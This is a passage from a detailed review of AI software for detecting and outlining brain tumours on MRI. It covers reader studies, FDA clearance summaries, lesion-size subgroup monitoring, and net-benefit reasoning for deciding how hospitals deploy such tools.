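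The two neuroradiologists found 43 and 44 of the 44 lesions without AI help, so they could hardly find more with it. With help, their false marks fell from 5 to 1 and from 9 to 4. The total time for 30 reports fell from 43 to 28 minutes for one neuroradiologist and from 101 to 80 minutes for the other, though the second reduction could be due to chance. Outlining time fell much more, from 55 to 5 minutes for the neurosurgeon and from 184 to 44 minutes for the radiation oncologist.

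Hong and colleagues do not report these results by tumour type, but they relate outlining time to tumour volume. Without help, the neurosurgeon needed about 32 seconds per lesion plus 15 seconds per cubic centimetre, and the radiation oncologist needed about 157 seconds per lesion plus 26 seconds per cubic centimetre. Software that draws the first outline can save most of that time, so it saves more on large tumours than on small ones. AI help improved detection most for small lesions.

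The fixed time per lesion also means that many small lesions can take longer to outline than one large one. By the same formulas, the radiation oncologist would need about 9 minutes for one tumour 30 mm across and 26 minutes for ten metastases of 5 mm each, although the ten together have less than a twentieth of the volume. Patients with many small metastases may therefore benefit most from automatic outlining. These figures are rough, because the formulas fit the radiation oncologist's times less well (R² = 0.57) than the neurosurgeon's (R² = 0.82).

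### Junior and senior readers

Doctors with less experience usually gain more accuracy from AI, but the difference varies a lot between tasks. In the Baoding study, sensitivity rose by 24.6 points for junior radiologists and 22 points for experienced ones, a gap that could easily be chance with four readers in one group and six in the other. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, a randomised crossover study of outlining metastases, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that residents (doctors still in specialist training) gained more than senior doctors. *AI supports brain tumour detection on MRI*, a summary of a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, reports that junior radiologists also improved with a system for detecting and naming gliomas and metastases.

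Experienced doctors tend to save more time instead. Lu and colleagues found that radiosurgery specialists saved more time and improved their outlines less than other doctors. In Hong and colleagues' study, the neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience cut reporting time by a median of 40% per case, compared with 12% for the one with 10 years.

The clearest evidence on reader experience comes from a study of language models by Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, published in *Radiology* in May 2026. Twelve doctors each read 40 difficult brain MRI scans, described what they saw and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on each doctor's description, and the doctor could revise the list. The results below are from AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, and the last column is calculated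 from them.

| Readers (four in each group) | Correct diagnosis listed, alone | Correct diagnosis listed, with GPT-4.1 | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 34% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 36% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 26% |

The neuroradiologists' gain was not significant (p = 0.086). A separate analysis in the preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, tested whether benefit falls as experience rises and found that it does (p = 0.005). Schramm and colleagues grouped doctors by training rather than by their unaided scores, so the result can't be due to doctors with unlucky first scores improving by chance.

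As with lesion size, most of the difference comes from how much each group missed on its own. Three models, including GPT-4.1, also did better with neuroradiologists' descriptions, listing the right diagnosis for 79% to 84% of cases, compared with 63% to 67% with descriptions by the neurology and neurosurgery residents. The neuroradiologists therefore had the best advice, but it was about as accurate as their own answers.

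The 40 cases included infections and other diseases as well as tumours, so the study doesn't show how much a language model helps with any one kind of tumour. The doctors always answered alone first, and no group took a second look without the model.

### Telling reader effects from lesion effects

Differences between readers can be mistaken for differences between lesions, or can hide them. In the image-sharpening study, the two neuroradiologists' results for metastases under 5 mm differed by 25 points on standard images, nearly three times the gain from sharpening.

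If the better reader had read only the lesions under 5 mm and the other only those from 5 to 10 mm, they would have found 81% and 79% of them, and lesion size would have seemed to make no difference. Sharpening would also have seemed to help both groups almost equally, with gains of 10 and 8 points. The study avoided this because both doctors read every scan in both versions.

Other studies are more exposed to the problem. In the study by Roh and colleagues, the outside company assigned scans to radiologists through its ordinary schedule. Four of the ten radiologists had five years of experience or less since qualifying, and only two had specialist training in neuroradiology. If those two worked more shifts after the software arrived, or read more of the patients with one small lesion, part of the gain would come from their training rather than the software. Roh and colleagues did not adjust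 for this. In the London trial, each radiologist read a different random set of scans. This is fair on average, but with so few metastases per reader, the cases would be unevenly spread across readers.

A difference in the size of the lesions that doctors miss can also be mistaken for a difference in how they use the software. Suppose junior doctors miss medium-sized and tiny lesions, while senior doctors miss only tiny ones. A detector that is good with medium lesions and poor with tiny ones would then help the juniors more, even if both groups treated its marks the same way. Improving the detector on tiny lesions would shrink that gap, but training senior doctors to trust the software more would not. The image-sharpening study shows no sign of this pattern, since lesions under 5 mm made up 64% of one reader's misses and 65% of the other's.

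Researchers can separate these effects if every reader reads every case with and without help, and if the analysis allows for differences between readers as well as between cases. For claims about experience, the sample size is the number of readers. Adding scans to a study with four junior radiologists would give more precise measurements of those four but little information about other junior radiologists.

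### Wrong marks and unfinished searches

AI help can do harm if a doctor accepts a false mark. The evidence from metastasis detection is fairly reassuring, because readers rejected most of the false marks. The software that Hong and colleagues tested made nine false marks on its own, but the two neuroradiologists who used it made one and four, fewer than each had made without it.

Doctors reject some of the software's correct marks as well as its wrong ones. Roh and colleagues show examples of both. In one case, the software marked a harmless vein as a metastasis, and the radiologist correctly overruled it. In another, it marked a small metastasis that the radiologist left out of the report. In a third, the software and the radiologist both classed a tiny bright spot as a metastasis, although another MRI sequence suggested a harmless cluster of small vessels. The radiologist may have followed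 the software or made the same mistake independently.

The overall agreement figures are ambiguous in the same way. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 between the software and the radiologists' reports, 0.81 between the reports and the experts' reference, and 0.77 between the software and the reference. The reports agreed more closely with the software than with the reference, which could mean that radiologists relied on the software or that the same faint lesions were hard for both radiologists and software.

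A doctor can check a mark on a scan more easily than a suggested diagnosis. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents worked on 40 difficult cases, half with a language model and half with an ordinary internet search. They listed the right diagnosis in 70 of 114 readings with the model (61%) and 53 of 114 with the search (46%). When the model had suggested the right diagnosis, they listed it in 60 of 73 readings (82%).

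In the other 41 readings, the model did not suggest the right diagnosis, and the residents were right in only 10 (24%). The model may have misled them, or these may have been the hardest cases, which they would have got wrong anyway. Comparing their results on the same cases when they used the internet search would help to tell which. Of the model's responses, 11.5% contained invented information.

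The same risk arises with Liu and colleagues' system, which covers only gliomas and metastases. The juniors' improvement on those two tumours does not show whether the system would help them diagnose lymphoma or anything else.

Lesions that the software leaves unmarked can also lead to harm. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to stop looking after finding something abnormal. If the software marks eight of a patient's ten metastases, the radiologist may stop before finding the other two. The risk should be greatest in patients with many lesions, because there are more marks to work through and more lesions the software could have missed.

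The possible loss depends on how good the detector is. In the Baoding study, radiologists accepted roughly 92% of the detector's correct marks. Suppose they do the same with another detector, and would find 69% of metastases under 5 mm without help, as the readers of standard images did.

| Small lesions the software marks | Lesions found if the radiologist still searches the rest of the scan | Lesions found if the radiologist checks only the marks |
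|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 90% |
| 78% | 87% | 72% |
| 60% | 83% | 55% |

The middle row uses the sensitivity for lesions under 5 mm calculated from *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm*. With that detector, stopping early would cut the gain from 18 points to 3. Below a sensitivity of about 75%, a radiologist who checked only the marks would find fewer lesions than one working without software. The figures in the middle column are probably too high, because the lesions that software misses are often hard for people to find too.

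A direct test would take the lesions the software missed and compare how many each radiologist finds with and without the software's marks on the screen. None of the reader studies described here reports this comparison. In the Baoding study, the effect would have been very hard to detect because the software missed only 1.7% of the lesions.

Researchers have seldom evaluated errors in software-assisted detection of brain metastases, according to *False-negative and false-positive outcomes of computer aided detection on brain metastasis* (2022). That study's data would suit such an evaluation well, because they include 148 patients with 1,066 metastases (an average of seven each), 152 people with none, and readings by six radiologists of differing experience. The company Robovision has registered a trial, *Automated Detection of Brain Metastases on MRI*, in which 12 readers will assess 200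 scans, half of them without metastases. The trial aims to show that radiologists do at least as well with the software as without it. That overall result could still hide worse performance in patients with many lesions, unless the researchers also count the lesions each reader finds that the software did not mark.

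## Approval records, hospital use and monitoring by subgroup

A hospital choosing software rarely has a reader study of the product. The main public evidence is often the summary the company filed with the US regulator, the FDA, before putting the product on sale.

### What the US clearance records contain

Brain tumour software usually reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not have to run a trial of whether doctors do better with the software. Innolitics, a consultancy that works on such applications, republishes the FDA's letters and the companies' summaries. None of the five summaries below reports a reader study.

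| Product | Tumours it may outline | Cleared | Test set | Lesions found | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBrain | Metastasis, meningioma, acoustic neuroma | March 2021 | 116 cases, 238 tumours | 90.3% | 0.68 |
| DeepMets | Metastasis of 10 mm or more | May 2025 | 158 patients, 289 lesions | 90.0% | 0.35 |
| Brainlab Elements | Metastasis, meningioma, nerve tumours, glioma | June 2025 | 412 patients, 1,878 outlined tumours | 85% | not given |
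| Neosoma Brain Mets | Metastasis | December 2025 | 70 patients | 90% | 0.57 |
| Oncology Virtual Expert | Glioma, grades 2 to 4 | June 2026 | 100 patients, 425 scans | not given | not given |

The FDA cleared these products to outline or measure tumours, not to diagnose them. The user of VBrain must already know the tumour type. A radiologist who used it to look for metastases in a new lung cancer patient would go beyond the cleared use, although the reader studies suggest that such software helps most by finding overlooked lesions.

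VBrain's 90.3% sensitivity is consistent with detecting 215 of 238 tumours. Its maker, Vysioneer, gives no results by tumour type, size or number, and does not state how many of the 238 were metastases. The later Stanford test provided some of this information for metastases, with a calculated sensitivity of 78% for those below 5 mm, but there seems to be no comparable breakdown for meningioma. The summary lists only a post-contrast T1 scan as input, but the software tested at Stanford also used a CT scan, so the two results may be for different versions.

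### The same 90% on different lesions

DeepMets, from Taiwan Medical Imaging, also found 90% of lesions, but every lesion in its test measured at least 10 mm, according to Innolitics' *TAIMedImg DeepMets* (2025). VBrain found 99% of the Stanford lesions in that size range. The comparison is rough, because the DeepMets scans came from 16 imaging facilities and had slices up to 5 mm thick. Still, a buyer who saw only the two 90% figures would think the products equally sensitive.

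The FDA cleared DeepMets only for metastases of 10 mm or more. At Stanford, 322 of the 430 lesions (75%) were smaller than that and would have fallen outside the cleared use. The limit is consistent with the company's testing, which did not include smaller lesions, but it excludes the size group in which doctors miss the most metastases.

DeepMets is the only one of the five with published results for patients with many lesions. In patients with more than 15, sensitivity was 80.0% and there were 0.75 false positives per scan, compared with 0.35 overall. The company describes its subgroup results as consistent, but lists the higher false-positive rate in its user documentation.

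The company does not give the size of that group, but an average of exactly 0.750 false marks is possible only if the number of patients is a multiple of four. If "more than 15 lesions" means lesions of 10 mm or more, there were four or eight such patients, because twelve would have had at least 192 of the 289 lesions, leaving too few for everyone else. With four patients and 65 lesions, sensitivity would have been 80% in that group and 93% in the rest. Four patients would be too few to tell whether the difference comes from the number of lesions or from something else about those scans.

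Neosoma tested its metastasis software on 70 patients from hospitals that had not supplied training scans. The FDA (2025) record gives a sensitivity of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.94). Neosoma compared results by hospital, scanner, race, age, sex, primary cancer and country, and found them consistent. The list does not include lesion size or lesion number, the two factors with the clearest effect on detection.

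The companies also set different passing standards. Neosoma's software would have passed with five false marks per scan, while DeepMets needed fewer than 0.5. Both companies claimed equivalence to VBrain, an existing product, and Taiwan Medical Imaging based its targets partly on devices the FDA had already cleared. A summary without a size breakdown can therefore become the benchmark for later products.

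### Results by tumour type

Brainlab, a German company, published the fullest breakdown by tumour type. The table comes from its summary for RT Elements 4.5, a radiation planning package, as republished by Innolitics. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Tumour type | Recall | 95% interval | Precision | Dice | Smallest tumours tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 0.84 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 3 mm |
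| Meningioma | 0.90 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 10 mm |
| Nerve tumours | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 10 mm |
| Glioma and related tumours | 0.85 | 0.74–0.94 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 10 mm |

Metastases had the lowest recall, but they were also the only tumours under 10 mm in the test, so the low recall could reflect tumour type, size or both. Separating the two effects would require results for metastases of 10 mm or more.

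Brainlab required the lower end of the confidence interval for recall to be at least 0.8. For glioma it was 0.74, and Innolitics notes that the summary does not explain this shortfall. Perhaps the rule applied only to all tumours together, for which the lower end was 0.83. That pooled result mostly reflects metastases. If each tumour counts as one independent observation, the widths of the intervals are consistent with roughly 1,300 metastases and only 50 gliomas.

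The glioma result may be good, since 0.85 is as high as the average for all tumours, but the test included too few gliomas to confirm it. Four days earlier, the FDA had cleared another Brainlab product, Elements 7.0, based on the same test. Its summary, also on Innolitics, gives the same averages without the intervals, so a hospital reading only that document would not learn how uncertain the glioma figure is.

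Cercare Medical, a Danish company, tested its glioma software on 100 patients. The summary in Innolitics' *CMN Capillary Function with Oncology Virtual Expert* (2026) gives a mean Dice score of 0.706 for enhancing tumour and 0.822 for the abnormal area on T2 and FLAIR. Cercare reports that scores rose with lesion volume, as expected because the same boundary error lowers Dice more in a smaller lesion, but it gives no figures by volume. It also reports consistent performance across tumour types, but 73 patients had glioblastoma and only two had oligodendroglioma, which is too few to show that the software performs as well on that type.

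Products also change after clearance. The FDA first cleared NeuroQuant Brain Tumor in 2021, and *Updated MRI-Based AI Software Offers Automated Segmentation and Volumetric Reporting* (Hall, 2025) describes an update that added new models for metastasis and meningioma. A hospital that tested the older version would need to test again, because results for one model don't show how well its replacement works.

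### A meningioma measuring tool at UCSF

Hospitals can also build their own software. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Pierre Nedelec, Andreas Rauschecker and colleagues developed a tool that measures a meningioma on all of a patient's past scans and plots its volume over time. It runs as soon as the images leave the scanner, and radiologists can see the outline used to calculate each volume. UCSF's *AI Improves Meningioma Measurement* (2026) reports that the university's AI oversight committee approved the tool for internal research and that the team has released it to a limited group of radiologists.

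Automating this task makes sense because a diameter measured by hand varies from slice to slice. But the meningiomas that doctors monitor are mostly small, and measurement errors matter most for small tumours. An outline 0.5 mm too small on every side understates the volume of a 30 mm tumour by 10% and that of a 10 mm tumour by 27%.

For that reason the tool shows a confidence interval around each volume. Krigel's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* describes the underlying research, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. The UCSF team trained its networks on 1,655 scans from 788 patients, including scans made after surgery, and tested them on 68 scans from 43 other patients and on 353 patients from elsewhere. This appears to be the study behind *Segmenting with Confidence*, in which the best version's range contained the true volume in 92.8% of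 cases.

The method, evidential deep learning, separates two reasons for doubt. An ordinary network gives each voxel a probability of being tumour. In the standard evidential version, the network calculates an amount of evidence for tumour, *a*, and an amount against, *b*. Then:

probability of tumour = (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*a* + *b* + 2)

With *a* = 18 and *b* = 0, the probability is 0.95 and the uncertainty 0.1. With no evidence either way, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty 1. With nine units of evidence on each side, the probability is also 0.5 but the uncertainty is 0.1. An ordinary network would give the last two voxels the same score, although the first lies in tissue unlike anything in the training data and the second has features of both tumour and normal brain.

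The UCSF team's uncertainty maps agreed well with the areas that neuroradiologists found ambiguous. Rauschecker told Krigel that future studies should include several hospitals and outlines from several experts, to compare the software's uncertainty with the disagreement between the experts.

Suppose a meningioma measures 4.0 cm³ with a 95% range of 3.6 to 4.4, and a year later it measures 4.6 cm³ with a range of 4.1 to 5.1. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.07, so growth is likely but not certain. But the same network probably makes similar errors on both scans, and these partly cancel, so the evidence for growth may be stronger.

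The overall 92.8% does not show whether the ranges are equally reliable for every kind of tumour. The average would also be 92.8% if one tumour in five were small and the range contained the true volume for 84% of small tumours and 95% of the others. The UCSF team is checking the tool by scanner type, age and sex. Tumour size, contact with the skull and previous surgery would be worth adding, since all three affect how well software outlines a meningioma.

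The ranges also do not guarantee that the software has found every tumour. If a network confidently misses a second meningioma, the report will give a precise volume for the first and omit the second.

### Metastasis software in routine use

The South Korean before-and-after study by Roh and colleagues is the closest thing to evidence from ordinary practice for metastasis detection. For outlining, AuntMinnie's *Vysioneer secures FDA clearance for brain tumor contouring software* (2021) mentions an 18-month clinical trial of VBrain at the National Taiwan University Hospital, in which sensitivity was 12.2% higher than with manual outlining. There seems to be no large prospective study (one that enrols patients in advance and follows them) that reports the benefit of such software by lesion size and number.

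Robovision's registered trial, NCT06727032, will not fill this gap. Syfrah (2024), a copy of the registry entry, lists it as a retrospective study, so the trial's readers assess stored scans. The trial takes place at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and was due to finish in October 2025. It measures accuracy, reading time and agreement between readers.

The trial excludes patients who have more than ten metastases, a primary brain tumour, cancer in the membranes around the brain, or tissue killed by radiation, and those who have had brain surgery. These rules make the correct answers easier to establish, but they also exclude many of the patients a cancer hospital scans repeatedly.

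A small number of patients with more than ten metastases can have a large share of the lesions. If 10 patients in every 100 have 20 metastases each and the other 90 have three each, those ten have 200 of the 470 lesions, or 43%. More than a quarter of the patients first selected for the image-sharpening study had more than ten metastases.

So even if the trial succeeds, it will leave several things unknown about these patients:

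- how many lesions the radiologist and the software both miss
- whether radiologists stop searching once the software has marked a dozen lesions
- whether checking all the marks takes longer than searching unaided
- whether a more complete count changes the choice between treating each lesion and treating the whole brain

Wang, Qu and colleagues report that in the VBrain test, the program found 90% of one patient's 52 metastases, with no false marks and no misses among lesions of 5 mm or more. That leaves about five lesions, all under 5 mm, for the doctor to find among 47 correct marks. The trial's exclusion rule would have kept this patient out.

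### Incident reports

There seems to be no published account of a patient injured because of brain tumour outlining or detection software. In its June 2026 summary, Cercare states that neither of the two earlier products it used for comparison, Neosoma's glioma software and its own stroke software, had been through a design-related recall. That statement does not cover metastasis tools.

The FDA collects reports of suspected device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors report voluntarily.

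A missed metastasis is unlikely to be reported to an adverse-event database. The software has not crashed or displayed an error, and a doctor has approved the final outlines. When the lesion appears on a later scan, the team may reasonably conclude that it is new, or blame the doctor who signed the plan. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, and hospitals that want to know how their software performs have to measure it.

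### Why the overall figure hides a problem

Overall sensitivity averages over all lesions, so a fall that affects only the small ones changes it less. With the Stanford mix, in which 38% of lesions were under 5 mm, and a sensitivity of 78% for these and 96% for the rest, overall sensitivity is 89.2%. If sensitivity for small lesions falls ten points to 68%, overall sensitivity falls only 3.8 points to 85.4%, which a hospital could easily put down to chance.

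A hospital can also detect a decline sooner by monitoring small lesions separately. To detect a fall from 78% to 68% with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about 116 confirmed small lesions. With this mix of sizes, that means about 305 lesions in total. To detect the corresponding fall in the overall figure, it would need about 454 lesions.

At Stanford there were 165 small lesions in 100 patients, so 116 would come from about 70 patients. This requirement holds only if misses are independent. If patients with small lesions have three each on average and misses within a patient are mildly correlated (0.2), the requirement rises by 40%, to about 160 lesions or 100 patients.

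Testing every month increases the number of false alarms, as testing many subgroups does. A hospital whose software had not changed would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. A CUSUM chart avoids this by keeping a running score. To detect the drop in sensitivity from 78% to 68% described above, the chart adds 0.375 for each missed small lesion and subtracts 0.137 for each detected one, and the score never drops below zero. Each weight is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at 68% sensitivity divided by its probability at 78%.

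While sensitivity stays at 78%, the score tends to drift back to zero. If sensitivity falls to 68%, the score tends to climb. If the hospital investigates whenever the score reaches 3, it would detect the fall after about 85 small lesions on average and would have a false alarm once in several hundred small lesions. A lower limit would detect problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

### A changed case mix or a worse model

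A fall in overall sensitivity does not prove that the software has become worse. In this invented example, overall sensitivity falls from 89.2% to 85.4% at both hospitals.

| | Share of lesions under 5 mm | Sensitivity under 5 mm | Sensitivity at 5 mm or more | Overall | Overall with the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both hospitals | 38% | 78% | 96% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Hospital A, later | 59% | 78% | 96% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
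| Hospital B, later | 38% | 68% | 96% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Hospital A has more small lesions than before, perhaps because it now scans in thinner slices or accepts patients with more metastases for radiosurgery. The software still works as well as before on lesions of each size. At hospital B, something has changed in the software or the images, such as a software update, a new scanner or a shorter wait between the gadolinium injection and the scan.

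The last column shows the later results with the original 38% share applied, which distinguishes the two. Researchers use the same standardisation to compare tumour types. Hospital A may still want to act, because its doctors now have to find more lesions that the software misses. But it would be a mistake to retrain the model to undo a supposed decline or to ask the supplier to reverse an update.

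A size band can also hide a change in the sizes of the lesions within it. If thinner slices reveal many 2 mm lesions, which are harder to detect, sensitivity for the group under 5 mm falls even though the software detects 4 mm lesions as well as before. Splitting the group at 3 mm would show this, but each half would take longer to collect enough lesions to be useful.

As well as counting hits and misses, a hospital would therefore need to record each lesion's diameter and tumour type, the number of lesions in the patient, whether the software marked the lesion and whether the doctor accepted the mark. It would also record the scanner, slice thickness and software version, so it could look for a cause when the figures change.

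### Waiting for the correct answer

On the day of the scan, a hospital can compare the software only with what radiologists recorded, which overstates the share of lesions the software finds. Suppose the software marks 78 of 100 small metastases. As in the earlier example, radiologists accept 92% of the correct marks and find 69% of the lesions left unmarked. They record 72 marked lesions and 15 unmarked ones, so the software appears to have found 72 of 87, or 83%, when it actually found 78%.

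If radiologists look only at the software's marks, the check fails completely. They record 72 lesions, all of which the software marked, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its apparent sensitivity rises as radiologists rely on it more.

A missed metastasis often shows up on the next scan, perhaps two or three months later, when it has grown. A reviewer then checks the earlier images to see whether it was visible, as Fairchild and colleagues did. Because hindsight makes faint spots look obvious, the reviewer should use a fixed rule for what counts as visible and should not know whether the software marked the spot. Some patients die or move to another hospital before their next scan, so follow-up also misses lesions, probably more in the sickest patients.

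The delay adds to the time needed to collect enough lesions. A hospital with ten suitable patients a month would need ten months to reach 100, and about three more for the last follow-up scans. By then the software could have been performing badly for over a year. To get results sooner, a hospital could have a second reader search a random sample of scans without seeing the software's marks, or pool its results with other hospitals.

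### Rules and registries

FDA clearance does not require a company to measure sensitivity by lesion size once its product is in use. The clearance letters to Neosoma and Cercare list general duties, such as reporting adverse events, controlling design changes and correcting faults. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have followed ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device makers, and Cercare's letter cites the updated rules.

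Some FDA guidance goes further, though it is not legally binding. The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, which Cercare lists as one it followed, recommends breaking down results by factors such as lesion size. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers their whole period of use. It recommends that companies report performance in relevant subgroups and describes how a plan for monitoring after release could support an application.

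A company can make planned updates to its software without a new application if the FDA has approved a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out what the company may change and how it will test the result. The FDA (2021) record for VBrain shows no such plan. For brain tumour software, a useful plan would require each update to match the old version on small lesions as well as on average across all lesions.

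In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect when it declines. The request imposes no requirements, but it shows that the agency considers the problem unsolved.

European law makes manufacturers responsible for more of the monitoring. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, companies must keep collecting safety and performance data after a product goes on sale and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring for medical AI that needs assessment by an outside body. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

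The AI Act also requires instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. This wording clearly fits groups defined by age or sex. It is less clear whether it covers patients with metastases under 5 mm or patients with more than ten metastases, so a hospital should ask the supplier for those figures.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which lets hospitals compare their results with one another's. It checks AI output against the radiologist's report. That works reasonably well for yes-or-no findings, such as bleeding in the brain. It works less well for metastases, because a lesion that both the software and the radiologist missed appears in neither record. Free-text reports also seldom give the size and position of every lesion. To track small metastases, a registry would need a list of each patient's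 lesions, corrected after the next scan.

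## Turning subgroup results into a deployment decision

A hospital has to decide how to use a program before it has monitoring results of its own, so it starts from results on other hospitals' patients. Its own patients may differ in how many have the finding (the prevalence) and in tumour size.

### Prevalence

Ruffle and colleagues calculated how prevalence would affect the outcomes of 1,000 scans if doctors gave gadolinium only where their model predicted enhancing tumour, keeping its sensitivity at 0.915 and its specificity at 0.744. The table adds two rows to theirs. One uses the model's results on the NHNN scans from London, calculated from the study's totals with and without those scans. The other uses an invented sensitivity.

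| Share of patients with enhancing tumour | Sensitivity | Specificity | Injections avoided | Enhancing tumours missed | Chance that a patient the model clears has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.4% (test set) | 0.915 | 0.744 | 155 | 76 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.915 | 0.744 | 414 | 42 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.744 | 546 | 25 | 5% |
| 30%, NHNN results | 0.877 | 0.702 | 528 | 37 | 7% |
| 30%, invented sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.744 | 596 | 75 | 13% |

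The model misses 8.5% of enhancing tumours in both the test set and a clinic where 30% of patients have one. The number of misses falls from 76 in the test set to 25 in the clinic because fewer patients there have an enhancing tumour.

The "injections avoided" column counts every patient the model clears, including those whose tumours it missed. In the test set, about half of the 155 patients who would have avoided an injection had tumours the model missed.

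Ruffle and colleagues treat sensitivity as a fixed property of the model, although their results show that it depends on tumour size. They suggest that a realistic proportion of follow-up scans with a tumour is 30%. In these scans, doctors are often looking for a small recurrence or a fragment left after surgery, whereas the test set had more large lesions than small ones. If sensitivity in the follow-up clinic were 0.75, the model would miss 75 tumours per 1,000 scans, about as many as in the test set, where tumours were three times as common.

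The number of avoided injections would rise from 546 to 596, because each extra miss also counts as an injection avoided, so a hospital that looked only at this number would prefer the worse result. The figure of 0.75 is invented for this clinic, but it is not extreme. The study's balanced accuracy and false alarms for children's scans imply that the model recognised enhancement in 15 of the 20 that showed it.

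The harm from a miss also depends on what the hospital did before. If it scanned without contrast and now uses the model to choose patients for a contrast injection, the 25 patients with missed tumours are no worse off, because they would not have had the injection before. If it injected everyone and now uses the model to skip some patients, the model has caused those 25 misses.

Ruffle and colleagues propose both uses, and would give a contrast scan to anyone whose prediction is positive or uncertain. But none of the 1,109 test scans reached the study's cut-off for high uncertainty, so at that cut-off the uncertainty check would have caught none of the roughly 84 scans in which the model missed enhancement.

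### Net benefit

Counting misses and avoided injections does not settle whether a model is worth using, because the two are not equally important. Net benefit puts them on one scale:

net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so an unnecessary biopsy counts a ninth as much as a cancer found. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

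The tool has to have a higher net benefit than acting on nobody, which scores zero, and than acting on everybody. A yes-or-no tool beats acting on everybody if the doctor's threshold is higher than the chance that a cleared patient has the disease, which is in the last column of the table above. In the 30% clinic that chance is 4.7%, so a doctor who would skip an injection at a 5% risk of enhancing tumour gains slightly from the model, equivalent to about two true positives per 1,000 patients. With the invented sensitivity, only a doctor willing to accept a risk of about 13% would gain.

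An accurate test can fail this check. *Decision curve analysis in the evaluation of radiology research* (Vickers and Woo, 2022) describes men whose prostate MRI puts their risk of high-grade cancer at about 65%. Using a further test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity to decide whom to biopsy is no better than biopsying all of them at any reasonable threshold. By the rule above, a man who tested negative would still have an 18% chance of high-grade cancer.

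The alternative to a brain lesion detector is usually a radiologist working without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector raises a radiologist's per-patient sensitivity from 78% to 90% and lowers specificity from 95% to 93%, whatever the reason for the scan. The radiologist uses it for patients with cancer elsewhere and suspected brain metastases, and for patients with a known meningioma who are being checked for a second tumour. Suppose also that doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one more patient with metastases, but only three to find one more with a small second meningioma, which they would probably just monitor.

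| Per 1,000 patients | Suspected metastases | Follow-up of a known meningioma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tumour to find | 300 | 20 |
| Extra patients correctly identified | 36 | 2.4 |
| Extra false alarms | 14 | 19.6 |
| False alarms worth one true finding | 9 | 3 |
| Change in net benefit | 36 − 14/9 = +34.4 | 2.4 − 19.6/3 = −4.1 |

The same detector, with the same effect on the same radiologist, is worth using in one clinic and harmful in the other. Most of the difference comes from prevalence. If doctors accepted nine false alarms in the meningioma clinic too, the gain would be 0.2 per 1,000 patients, which is practically nothing. (Software that measures how fast a known meningioma is growing supports a different decision and needs its own calculation.)

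Suppose a hospital scans 400 metastasis patients and 600 meningioma patients each year. It gains 13.8 on the first group and loses 2.5 on the second, for a net gain of 11.3. Reporting only that total would make the detector look good for both groups, but using the detector only for suspected metastases would avoid the loss.

Subgroup results add up in this way in general, as Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. A hospital can therefore choose the best policy for each group separately, and the choices conflict only if they compete for something scarce, such as radiologists' time. They also adjust the formula for comparing groups:

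subgroup net benefit = share without the disease + λ × net benefit

λ is how much treatment helps a patient whose disease is found, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully effective. The first term is there because the ordinary formula scores a policy of treating nobody as zero in every group, although it does most harm where the disease is most common. For a small meningioma that doctors would only monitor, λ is close to zero, and finding it sooner adds little however accurate the software is.

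### The options and the evidence each needs

**Using the software on everyone** requires evidence from reader studies that no sizeable group of patients does worse with it, though the gains need not be equal. If adding the software changes one answer in eight, as the figures from the London trial implied, it takes about 190 independent readings in a subgroup to measure the change in accuracy to within 5 percentage points either way. That trial had about 55 readings of meningiomas.

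A hospital can limit the software by tumour type only if it knows the type before the software runs. It does for most follow-up scans but not for new tumours, so in practice the limit would be based on the reason for the scan, such as checking a lung cancer patient for metastases. The hospital also needs results for each tumour type that are standardised by lesion size. Without them, the rule could exclude large metastases that the software handles well and admit small meningiomas that it handles poorly.

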